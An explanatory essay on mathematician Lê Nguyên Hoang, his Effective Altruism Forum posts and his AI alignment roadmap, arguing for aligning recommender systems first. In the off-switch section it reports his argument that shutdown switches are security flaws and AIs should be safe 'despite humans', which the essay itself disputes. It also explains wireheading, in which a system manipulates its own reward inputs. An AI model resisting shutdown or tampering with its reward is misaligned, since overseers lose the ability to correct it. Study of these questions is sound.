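# Lê Nguyên Hoang, effective altruism and longtermist AI safety

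## Who is Lê Nguyên Hoang, and how did he come to effective altruism?

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician, AI safety researcher and science communicator, best known for the French-language YouTube channel Science4All. He also co-founded Tournesol, a platform that recommends videos based on its users' ratings. Between 2019 and 2021 he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. He adopted much of the movement's thinking about the dangers of AI and urged its members to start with the recommendation algorithms that billions of people already use. He later became more critical of AI safety organisations close to the movement and of their ties to AI companies.

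### A mathematician on YouTube

*Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the biography on Hoang's website, lists an engineering degree from the École Polytechnique in France, a doctorate in applied mathematics from the École Polytechnique de Montréal and a postdoctoral post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015. He then worked as a scientist and communicator at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he managed two YouTube channels, Wandida for short courses and ZettaBytes for interviews with researchers. He says on his English-language channel that his research dealt with the safety and ethics of collaborative machine learning, in which many parties contribute to training one model.

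His doctorate was in Bayesian game theory. In a Bayesian game, each player knows something the others do not and assigns probabilities to what the others know. The players are in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when none of them can raise their expected payoff, given those beliefs, by changing only their own strategy. On LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and AI, Hoang told a reader that one of his main findings was that Bayesian players who meet repeatedly end up in a stable equilibrium of this kind, even if each observes only their own payoff. He also studied mechanism design, which is about writing rules that give people a reason to be honest. He was interested in how far honest Bayesians can agree once a few malicious people have infiltrated the group, but had not yet found time to work on it. A version of this problem arises for any algorithm meant to learn from the public's judgements.

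The first of his books, *La formule du savoir*, translated as *The Equation of Knowledge*, is about Bayesianism. On this view a belief is a matter of degree, and a rational person revises it by Bayes's rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the probability they should give it afterwards. The probability rises most when the evidence was likely under the hypothesis but otherwise surprising. Hoang wrote the second book, *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, about how to make AI beneficial, with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a fellow researcher at EPFL. He wrote the third, *Turing à la plage*, with Rachid Guerraoui. The French-language podcast Le Futurologue later credited him with six books.

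Science4All began in April 2012 as a website where researchers and enthusiasts were to write about science for each other. Many of Hoang's friends promised articles but few wrote them, so he wrote the articles himself, found that he loved it, and went on to make videos. According to Le Futurologue, the channel has 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views. Hoang expected this audience to be the core readership of his book on AI.

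### The movement and its vocabulary

In the *William MacAskill* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman introduced MacAskill as one of the originators of effective altruism, which he described as using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible with our time and money. One way to do this is to compare charities. GiveWell says on its *Kurzgesagt* welcome page that it looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and it recommends only a few.

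A comparison between charities leaves open which problem to work on in the first place. Effective altruists call that question cause prioritisation, and they usually approach it by asking about scale (how much good would solving the problem do?), tractability (how far does extra effort go towards solving it?) and neglectedness (how little effort does it receive now?). One common way of writing the test makes the three factors multiply:

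good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first fraction is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar does. An extra million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has one million but adds only 0.1% to that of a field that has a billion, so a large problem that already attracts a lot of money can rank below a smaller one that attracts almost none. The formula's inputs are often little better than guesses, particularly for tractability. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists the movement's current main causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk and "meta" work on the movement itself.

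AI and biological risk are on that list largely because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so longtermists consider even a small reduction in existential risk very valuable. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A person can be an effective altruist without being a longtermist, and many people give to malaria charities for quite different reasons.

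AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people value or intend. The EA Forum's *AI alignment* entry notes that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, ranks alignment among its highest priorities. Much of the concern is with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. But the definition of alignment applies equally to simpler systems, and Hoang's dealings with the movement largely centred on this point.

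The simpler system he had in mind was the recommender system, an algorithm that chooses which videos, posts or products each user is shown. It typically learns from past behaviour which items keep people watching or clicking, and ranks new items accordingly. In another LessWrong comment, Hoang considered whether YouTube's recommender system counts as an existential risk. He reasoned that an algorithm that maximises engagement will recommend addictive material, some of which angers and radicalises viewers, and that this anger raises international tension and therefore the risk of nuclear war. He granted that the increase might not be dramatic, but said it seemed to be happening already. Each step is plausible, but he didn't quantify any of them, so the comment is better evidence of how he was thinking than of the size of the risk.

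### From superintelligence to the Forum

The order of Hoang's work suggests that he came to the movement through AI and Bayesian reasoning rather than charity. The twenty-fifth episode of Science4All's series on AI, *De l'IA à la superintelligence*, was about "AI takeoff", the passage from machines below human level to machines far above it. According to the episode's description on BetaSeries, many people expect this passage to be fairly fast and hard to predict, which would make it a kind of time bomb. The video dates from December 2017 at the earliest, since the description links to a paper from that month on a program that taught itself chess and shogi.

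The other links introduced viewers to the literature on AI risk. Hoang sent them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and his talk *The End of Humanity*, the collected essays of LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's page on AI takeoff, and the YouTube channel of Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. He also linked to a survey asking AI researchers when machines would overtake people, and to an article by the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye denying that any machine had passed the Turing test. The next episode was to present five catastrophe scenarios caused by an AI. By about 2018, then, French speakers could find the movement's main arguments about AI on a popular mathematics channel.

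The Robustly Beneficial podcast, which was running by February 2020, focused instead on AI ethics. Each week Hoang, El Mhamdi and a third host, Louis, explained the main ideas of one relevant paper and looked for its limits. Some episodes drew on research about advanced AI. The eleventh covered AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess answers too hard to check directly. For the sixth, on whether autonomous weapons can be safe, the hosts listed *Slaughterbots*, a short film from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. The eighth covered Hoang's own 2018 paper, *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*.

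Most of the remaining episodes were about technology people already used. The tenth, recorded during the coronavirus pandemic, covered misinformation on social media. Later ones covered contact-tracing apps, whether seeing opposing views makes people more polarised, and the online contest between supporters and opponents of vaccination. In the twenty-third, the hosts discussed *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 Netflix documentary on social media, and explained where they disagreed with it. In two or three years, Hoang's public material had moved a long way from AI takeoff towards social media, although he never dropped the older subject.

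On the Forum, under the user name len.hoang.lnh, he published four posts:

- *Our forthcoming AI Safety book*, with El Mhamdi, on 30 August 2019, the date in the EA Forum archive;
- *Quantum computing concerns?*, some time after December 2018;
- *Short-Term AI Alignment as a Priority Cause*, on 10 February 2020;
- *Google's ethics is alarming*, in 2021.

In the first of these, El Mhamdi and Hoang asked for comments on the manuscript of *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, which was due at the publisher a month later. They planned to call it "AI kills", with a milder subtitle, and admitted that the phrase was clickbait. One commenter warned that a book for the general public could shape the discussion in many unintended ways, and was not persuaded when they first defended the title. They then agreed to replace it with the subtitle, about the "fabulous enterprise" of making AI robustly beneficial. The last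 chapter suggested ways for readers to help, including funding research, learning machine learning, setting up discussion groups and following 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum.

*Quantum computing concerns?* has little to do with AI, but it is a good example of how Hoang used the Forum. He had been preparing a video on Shor's algorithm, which a quantum computer could use to break the public-key encryption that protects banks and much of the internet. His draft ended by reassuring viewers that existing machines were far too small. When he checked the figures, he expected about 50 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but found that the company IonQ had reported in December 2018 that its machine could grow to 160. He assumed that breaking a key takes about as many qubits as the key has bits, so a machine would need about 4,000. Machines would reach that number in three years if the count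 tripled every year, or in seven and a half if it doubled every eighteen months.

He worried more about panic than about the theft of secrets. Banks that suspected a quantum attack might freeze all accounts, which would stop payments and then supply chains. Large information systems take weeks or months to update safely, so the resulting shortages could lead to civil or even global war. He called this "perhaps" a catastrophic risk, but not an existential one, a distinction from the movement's vocabulary. He also said he was sceptical of his own concern because he had never seen anyone else raise it.

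The replies were mostly calming. One commenter pointed out that organisations have strong reason to change their encryption as soon as they hear of machines with a few hundred qubits, so only a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could surprise them. Others, among them a doctoral student in quantum computing, noted that the American standards agency NIST was already running a competition to choose encryption that quantum computers could not break. Hoang's estimate also failed to account for error correction, which greatly increases the number of physical qubits a useful machine needs. He called the first reply reassuring and added that a doctoral student in post-quantum cryptography he had met the week before had told him about a competition to set the new standards.

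By his third post, Hoang was writing as a member of a small group with a programme. In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, Hoang (2020) argued that aligning the algorithms already in wide use should come first, regardless of one's views on AGI. He compared the proposal with the movement's own causes. In public health, for example, he thought a better recommender system could bring the Malaria Consortium, one of GiveWell's recommended charities, to the attention of far more donors. When a commenter asked for a case based on scale, neglectedness and tractability, he supplied one and conceded that tractability was the hardest of the three to estimate.

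Hoang presented *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* as the result of years of reflection by a few people, most of them in Lausanne. They had produced a wiki as well as the book and the podcast. They had also started a research group at EPFL, which had papers at leading machine learning conferences, and were setting up an AI safety company, Calicarpa, to use the group's results. A researcher in Morocco, whom they had persuaded to work on the same questions, was looking for three postdoctoral researchers. The Forum was one of several outlets for the project, which had its own base and had to find its own funding.

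In *Google's ethics is alarming*, Hoang shared a new Science4All video about Google's treatment of its AI ethics researchers and complained that "even" effective altruists were neglecting the issue.

The evidence that Hoang considered himself an effective altruist is a single word, "other", in the 2019 post, where he and El Mhamdi wrote that their title had been questioned "especially by other EAs". Elsewhere he tended to write about the movement from a slight distance, as when he reported having met "a sort of contempt for short-term agendas within EA". His Forum profile does not use the label and describes him as a doctor in mathematics, an AI alignment and safety researcher, a Bayesian, and a science YouTuber, podcaster and writer.

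## What did he take from Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky?

Hoang draws on the AI risk literature most clearly in two works. In *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem* (2018), he proposed a research programme for giving AI systems moral values. He took the phrase "value-loading problem" from Bostrom and opened the paper with Bostrom's remark that the problem deserves some of the next generation's best mathematicians. He later rewrote the paper as *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*. The second work is *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), which El Mhamdi and Hoang summarised for the Forum in three theses: making AIs beneficial is urgent, it is a huge challenge, and so all sorts of talented people should have the best possible conditions to help.

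Across the paper's successive versions, Hoang credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with the argument that disaster is the default outcome. He cites papers co-written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on learning values from behaviour and on off-switches. He cites Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for the difference between what people want and what they would want to want. For wireheading, in which a machine seizes control of its own reward, he instead cites Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which notes that Bostrom had already used the word in 2014. The bibliographies also include Peter Singer's book on effective altruism and MacAskill's doctoral thesis on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right.

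### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could pursue nothing but paperclips. El Mhamdi and Hoang present the thesis by name in chapter 10 of the book. Hoang does not name it in the paper, but he uses the paperclip example, in which the machine redirects the whole economy towards paperclips and gets rid of any humans who stand in the way.

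The thesis establishes only that such a machine is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later Forum post, points out that this is easily confused with the claim that a highly intelligent machine is about equally likely to have any goal at all, which is much harder to defend. Hoang does not need the stronger claim, because he has a separate reason to expect bad goals. Designers cannot measure goodness directly, so they give a machine a measurable substitute. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, as when students graded by exams study for the exams. In a later version of the paper, Hoang cited a mathematical result of his own with El Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault. According to this result, if the gap between the measure and the true goal has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare, then maximising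 the measure eventually makes its correlation with the goal negative.

Instrumental convergence is why a bad goal might be dangerous as well as useless. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* entry describes it as an expected overlap in the intermediate goals of advanced AI systems, since some things are useful for almost any final goal. The usual examples are self-preservation, goal preservation and acquiring resources. Hoang adds self-replication and self-improvement, and says the same applies to people, since anyone who wants to do a lot of good should look after their health, read a lot, and acquire money and influence.

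He applied both ideas to future AI, and the book also applies orthogonality and Goodhart's law to present systems. Goodhart's law, with attention as the measure, is enough to explain the harms that El Mhamdi and Hoang blame on recommender systems, such as polarisation and addiction. Those harms don't require a machine that protects itself or gathers resources.

### What people want, and what they would want to want

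If designers cannot write the goal down, a machine might learn it by watching people. Russell and Andrew Ng proposed a method for this in 2000, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward r at each step and looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it the best choice. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour (one that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour), so the method also needs assumptions about what people value and how competently they pursue it.

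Hoang was wary of the second assumption. Someone who watches cat videos every evening appears to value cat videos, but might wish they preferred mathematics videos. He calls the existing taste a preference and the wished-for one a volition. Here he follows Yudkowsky, who proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as those extrapolated wishes agree. Hoang argued for going beyond present preferences because human judgement is full of biases and moral standards change. Most people now reject what earlier generations thought about slavery and homosexuality, and he saw no reason to think that our other intuitions will all survive.

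He suggested, only as a starting assumption, that people's answers to direct questions might reflect their volitions better than their behaviour does. He treated volition mainly as a problem of predicting what a better-informed version of a person would choose. He suggested learning the discount factor in the same way, so that people's extrapolated wishes would determine how much weight the far future gets. Nobody can observe the better-informed person, so there is little to check the prediction against. Hoang worried more about trust, since people may find their better selves' judgements repellent.

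Yudkowsky's condition that the wishes agree also leaves open what to do when they don't. Hoang had published on voting theory and looked for an answer there. The first obstacle is the number of options. A decision with thirty yes-or-no features has 2³⁰ possible outcomes, more than a billion, and nobody can rank that many policies for moderating videos. He therefore favoured "virtual democracy". Each person compares a few pairs of options, an algorithm uses the answers to model that person's preferences, and the preferences predicted by the models are counted as votes. Other researchers had already tried this on dilemmas for self-driving cars, kidney donation and the distribution of donated food. In the food project, participants could interact with their own model, which was meant to help them trust the result.

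In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. In the book, El Mhamdi and Hoang called it a primitive form of coherent extrapolated volition, but they thought it unsatisfactory because its voters were not representative and it dealt with only one kind of dilemma.

### A video recommendation in five steps

Hoang's roadmap splits alignment into five jobs and gives each a person's name. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which he and his colleagues wrote, calls it the ABCDE roadmap. In the order in which information flows:

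- Erin collects data and makes sure that it is reliable.
- Dave infers from the data what state the world is probably in.
- Charlie scores how desirable each possible state is, using the volitions described above.
- Bob turns the scores into rewards.
- Alice chooses the actions, aiming for the highest total reward.

Suppose Alice is a video recommender and has just shown a mathematics lecture to our viewer of cat videos. Erin reports that the lecture played to the end. Dave gives a 40% probability that the viewer followed it and 60% that they left the room. Charlie gives 10 points to a lecture followed and none to a lecture played to an empty room. A cat video would have earned a certain 3. The simplest rule for Bob is to pay out the expected score:

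reward = Σ P(state) × desirability(state) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

The lecture was the better choice, and Alice learns to recommend more lectures. But Alice could also learn to make viewers merely look attentive in the data, for instance by prompting them to click "I liked this" before they can close the window. If Dave then infers with certainty that the viewer followed the lecture, the reward rises to 10 even though the viewer has learned nothing more.

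This is wireheading, which Everitt and Hutter separate from the broader problem of reward hacking. Reward hacking includes any way of earning unintended reward, such as exploiting a badly written rule. In wireheading, the system interferes with the process that produces the reward. El Mhamdi and Hoang compare it to a person taking drugs. In one version of the paper, Hoang imagined an extreme case in which Alice devotes all of Earth's resources to misleading Erin, Dave and Charlie.

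His remedy is for Bob to base Alice's reward on something other than the expected score. Bob should reward her for protecting and improving the other components, perhaps by subtracting a penalty when Dave reports a lot of uncertainty. This would give Alice a reason to obtain better data, but also a reason to make Dave overconfident, since she would incur no penalty if he were wrongly certain. Hoang acknowledged that Bob would need a way to estimate how well the other components were working, and that nobody knew how to do this. In the book, he and El Mhamdi called the design of such rewards perhaps the most critical and most neglected challenge in making AI robustly beneficial.

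The roadmap also draws on distributed computing, the study of systems spread over many machines, which has little connection to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. El Mhamdi worked on it at EPFL. YouTube's recommender already runs on many computers, any of which may crash or come under an attacker's control. Engineers call a system Byzantine fault tolerant if it still works when some of its parts behave maliciously. Hoang wanted many copies of each component and an aggregation rule that a few bad copies could not upset. If five copies of Bob, the component that sends rewards, send 4, 5, 5, 6 and 1,000,000, their mean is 200,004 but their median is still 5. The median remains sensible as long as fewer than half of the copies are corrupt. An attacker could get around this by adding new copies that behave well until they form a majority, and Hoang had no firm solution to that problem.

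Attackers can also poison the examples a system learns from, or alter an input imperceptibly so that the system misclassifies it. Posting on the Forum as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang noted that content creators adapt to every small change in a recommender, much as websites adapt to search engines. He considered this part of the normal working environment of the most influential algorithms, and thought any solution to alignment had to cope with it.

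### The off-switch

Hoang's sharpest disagreement with Russell is about switching machines off. Russell's idea is that a machine will accept shutdown if it is unsure of its goal and believes that people know better. He worked this out with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in a model called the off-switch game. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to that person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and blocks only the harmful plan, waiting is worth 5, so the robot does best by leaving the switch in human hands. More generally, if U is the plan's unknown value:

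E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the two alternatives. The argument depends on the person's judgement. If they decide wrongly with probability p, waiting in this example is worth only 5 − 9p, and the robot does better by acting alone once p exceeds 4/9.

Hoang questioned this assumption. A superintelligent system would probably believe it could do a better job than any human overseer. A recommender system handles too much data for people to supervise it properly or take over its work. He was also sceptical of "safe interruptibility", which changes a system's learning algorithm so that it does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Companies or countries in a race might find such constraints too burdensome and drop them. El Mhamdi had co-written one of the papers on the technique.

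In the book, El Mhamdi and Hoang went further and argued that the switch may itself be a security flaw. A hacker could press it, as could a tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer. Software engineers consider this kind of access a backdoor and try to avoid it. They concluded that AIs should be safe "despite humans". El Mhamdi and Hoang also doubted that anyone could use the switch when it mattered, because stopping YouTube's algorithm would probably mean convincing a large part of the company's board. In EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, El Mhamdi said that millions of people already cannot turn off their smartphones, because apps have learned to keep them attached.

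These are good reasons to guard a switch carefully, for example by requiring several people to approve its use, but much weaker reasons to do without one. Hoang thought it highly unlikely that the first versions of his reward system would be free of flaws, and warned that even slight flaws could have very bad results. Somebody would then need a way to stop the system. His alternative was to program corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction, into the rewards from the start, but that is the unsolved part of Bob's job. Until someone solves it, Russell's approach at least offers a fallback. Hoang softened his position in a later version of the paper, writing that a switch "may or may not be useful" and could matter more in a system with several Alices.

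### At least 1% by 2025

Hoang argued in 2018 that human-level AI should be given at least a 1% chance of arriving by 2025, and he and El Mhamdi repeated the figure in the book, calling it very conservative. The paper defines human-level AI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition taken from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The aggregate forecast in that survey was a 10% chance by 2025. In an earlier survey reported in Bostrom's book, the median estimate was a 10% chance by 2022.

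Hoang did not trust the experts much, but he thought their errors made an early date more likely. They had expected machines to need another twelve years to master Go, and AlphaGo did it within months. Greater uncertainty also makes extreme outcomes more probable. At one point he concluded that the right figure was at least 10%. He also adapted an argument from Alan Turing, who had compared the size of a program with the number of connections in the brain. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, and the largest AI systems of 2017 took up about 10¹¹ bits. Hoang found it quite believable that AI would pass the brain's complexity by 2025.

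By the end of 2025, machines could not do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is very little evidence for or against a floor of 1%, because someone who gave the event exactly 1% was also 99% confident that it would not happen. It is slightly stronger evidence against the 10% figure. Someone who began with equal trust in a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 10% should now give the second a weight of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. The outcome would be strong evidence only against a much higher forecast, such as 90%. No single outcome could show that 1% was too low or too high, but a long list of Hoang's 1% forecasts could, if the events happened far more or less often than one time in a hundred.

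One argument behind the number, Turing's comparison, assumes that a program as complex as the brain would be about as capable, which does not follow. The practical argument for safety work requires only that the probability was not negligible when Hoang was writing. He thought that people working on safety should plan for near-worst cases, and that preparations would take years. El Mhamdi and Hoang also said explicitly that their first thesis, that making AIs beneficial is urgent, did not depend on human-level AI.

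### YouTube first, and "AI kills"

*Le Fabuleux Chantier* begins its case for urgency in chapter 2 with YouTube, where people watched more than a billion hours of video a day and 70% of views came from recommendations. Human-level AI enters the argument only in chapter 6. Hoang (2020) followed the same order in *The fabulous endeavor*, a talk about the book, starting with the recommender system and then sketching the roadmap. Bostrom had called the ethics of AI "philosophy with a deadline", meaning that humanity must settle what it values before superintelligence arrives. For El Mhamdi and Hoang, the deadline had passed, because they applied the phrase to algorithms that were already deciding what to show people.

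The working title, "AI kills", came from the same part of the book. Chapter 3 covers the spread of anti-vaccination material and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar, and its authors argue that AI already kills as a side effect of maximising attention. They expected people to misuse the title, but believed they could justify it to a calm person in three minutes.

Forum readers were less confident. One thought that a milder title would attract fewer but better-informed readers and would be less likely to make the subject political. The same reader thought AI safety lacked academic talent, and doubted that it needed to become a hot topic in companies that did no AI research. Hoang replied that targeted discussions might not reach enough people, and that his public talks had gone well with all sorts of audiences, though he greatly feared what the media might do. He added that the first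 chapter contained an apology for the title, but conceded that this would only affect people who read the book. An anonymous reader replied that they were not convinced this justified the title, but gave no reason.

Another commenter objected that the title treated AI as a person, when an AI is only a function that makes predictions from its inputs. Hoang agreed that treating AI this way had bad side effects and said the book should probably discuss it, but he defended it as a useful way to anticipate what reinforcement learning systems will do. He and El Mhamdi dropped the title and published the book as *Le fabuleux chantier pour rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique*.

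## Why did he tell effective altruists to put recommendation algorithms first?

*Le Fabuleux Chantier* began its case for urgency with YouTube, and in February 2020 Hoang asked effective altruists to put recommendation algorithms first too. In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, he said that aligning algorithms already in wide use was the greatest priority cause of the day, whether or not readers worried about AGI.

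### One problem behind the others

Hoang argued that people who work against disease, factory farming or existential risk all need the public to learn certain things and act on them. He thought that a handful of algorithms now controlled the flow of information more than all humans combined, and that YouTube's, with 2 billion users, controlled the most. He concluded that aligning these algorithms would help all the movement's causes at once.

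He began with public health. The World Health Organization had reported 140,000 deaths from measles in 2018, and anti-vaccination propaganda seemed to be slowing the vaccination of children. If better information could have prevented even 10% of those deaths, he wrote, better recommendations could save tens of thousands of lives. But 10% of 140,000 is 14,000, and the percentage is a guess. Many people who die of measles live where the vaccine is hard to get, so better recommendations would not have saved them. He also hoped that recommender systems could direct people with depression to useful therapeutic material.

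On animal suffering, he thought most people did not know how large and cruel industrial farming is. An aligned algorithm could introduce viewers to communities that enjoy trying meat substitutes, and interest young biologists in inventing better ones. It could also improve how people think. Social media tends to reward offensive and sarcastic posts with likes, and Hoang wanted it to connect people with communities that reward intellectual honesty and changing one's mind.

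He raised existential risk last and admitted that it was his real motive. He thought that working on short-term alignment was the most effective way to raise the chance of aligning AGI. In his view, it would give researchers practice on a similar problem, and recommender systems could promote videos about the long-term future. Above all, he expected AGI alignment to need thousands of scholars and professionals, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and thought that arguments about present-day algorithms would persuade them more easily than talk of AGI.

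Hoang could reasonably offer effective altruists an argument that did not depend on his own motive, but he then had to defend two claims: that aligning recommender systems does more good in the near term than anything else effective altruists could do, and that it is the best route to safe AGI.

### The missing comparison

The first commenter replied that Hoang had shown the work was plausibly worth doing, but not that it was better than other work. The commenter said that health problems in poor countries already had well-known solutions that didn't need AI. To help animals, they thought targeted advertising would probably achieve more than realigned recommendations, and campaigns aimed at companies might be more cost-effective still. Another reader downvoted the post because they thought anyone who names a "greatest priority cause" should compare it with other causes on scale, tractability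 and neglectedness, though not necessarily with numbers.

Hoang, posting as len.hoang.lnh, told the second reader that YouTube now had more views than Google had searches, and that a few studies had found that repeated exposure to information strongly affects beliefs and habits. He argued that because this influenced every other cause, the problem was at least as large as any of them. That does not follow, because reach measures how many people an algorithm touches but not how much it changes each of them, and an influence on every cause may be very small.

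He found tractability harder to estimate. Google, Facebook and Twitter had recently taken steps towards more ethical algorithms. This suggested that pressure could work, but also that the problem was less neglected than he claimed. A near-perfect recommender system was out of reach, since building one would essentially mean solving AGI safety, but he expected many small changes to help.

Two other Forum users, Vendrov and Nixon, had already estimated in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually.

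Their main argument, like Hoang's, was about AGI. Recommender systems have to learn what people want from imperfect feedback, and they face constant manipulation by organisations as powerful as intelligence agencies. They also have millions of users, so researchers would soon find out whether a method works. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1% to 10% of the AGI alignment problem. They combined this with an estimate by 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce that risk by about 1%:

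reduction in AI risk = (1% to 10%) × 1% = 0.01% to 0.1%

They then scored the problem using 80,000 Hours' logarithmic point system, which adds up scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability. Recommender systems got 20 to 23 points for their direct effects and 23 to 26 for their contribution to reducing AI risk. Climate change had 20 and AI risk itself had 27, so recommender systems were not the top priority even at the high end of their range. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

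Hoang commented that the two had underestimated the problem's scale and neglectedness and overestimated its tractability. He thought aligning a recommender system might even be harder than aligning AGI, because people would have to get its goal right without an AGI's help. Getting the leading companies to agree to align their systems looked just as hard as the technical work. He concluded that recommender systems were a perfect practice ground. His first two corrections raise the problem's priority, while the third lowers it. Because the three factors are multiplied together and he gave no figures, we can't tell whether the problem should move up or down the ranking.

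He later told the post's first commenter that Vendrov and Nixon's low confidence showed how neglected the area was. Their low confidence may equally mean that the effects are small or hard to measure.

### Is there a problem to fix?

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, questioned whether recommender systems were doing much harm. He went through the four sources Vendrov and Nixon had given. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. Another was about phones reducing people's cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why recommender systems should be blamed when email could just as easily be responsible. He argued that without a specific problem to solve, nobody can be confident that a change will do more good than harm. For instance, an interface that let people describe in plain words what they wanted to see might help them search for proof that their political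 opponents are terrible.

A note added to Vendrov and Nixon's post in October 2021 acknowledged that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", but said the main argument, about AGI, did not strongly depend on that evidence. Shah also answered the AGI argument, saying that people who care mainly about AGI should do whatever seems best for AGI, which he did not expect to be work on recommender systems.

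This objection applies to Hoang as well, given his motive. His best reply is the one about recruitment. To support it, he said he had talked to people in social science, healthcare, education, the media and AI safety, and that after about thirty minutes essentially all of them admitted they had overlooked the problem. That shows he was persuasive in conversation, but not that many of them would go on to work on AGI.

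An engineer on Netflix's recommender system raised a more practical difficulty. The system was already aligned in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer its recommendations to random ones, but the engineer did not know how to measure alignment beyond that, or how to tell whether anyone was making progress.

### What Facebook found in 2012

Hoang agreed that the impact of recommender systems was very hard to quantify, but pointed the first commenter to one experiment. In 2013, he wrote, Facebook removed 10% of negative posts from some users' feeds and 10% of positive posts from others'. After only a week, the first group was posting more positive content and the second more negative content.

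He had the direction of the results right but not all the details. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English during one week of January 2012. Whenever a person in the experimental groups loaded their feed, each post containing a positive word (or, for other users, a negative one) had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in what everyone wrote.

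People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The usual way to express such differences is Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Here d ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. If word use follows a bell curve and two groups differ by a d of 0.02, a random person from the higher group will score higher than a random person from the lower group about 50.6% of the time, barely above chance.

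The three researchers argued that effects this small still matter on a network the size of Facebook. They calculated that in early 2013 even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Both they and Hoang described the intervention as minimal, and he thought that an aligned recommender system, free to change the entire feed for much longer than a week, could do far more. The experiment could not test that. It counted words, which are an imperfect guide even to feelings, so it also could not show whether people would vaccinate their children or give to better charities.

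The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Verma added that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the journal's policy when it collected the data.

### Larger changes, small effects

Researchers have since made bigger changes to people's feeds, with their consent. Most of these studies measure affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. Respondents usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

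Researchers ran two experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. Nyhan and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims. Guess and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but did not become significantly more or less polarised.

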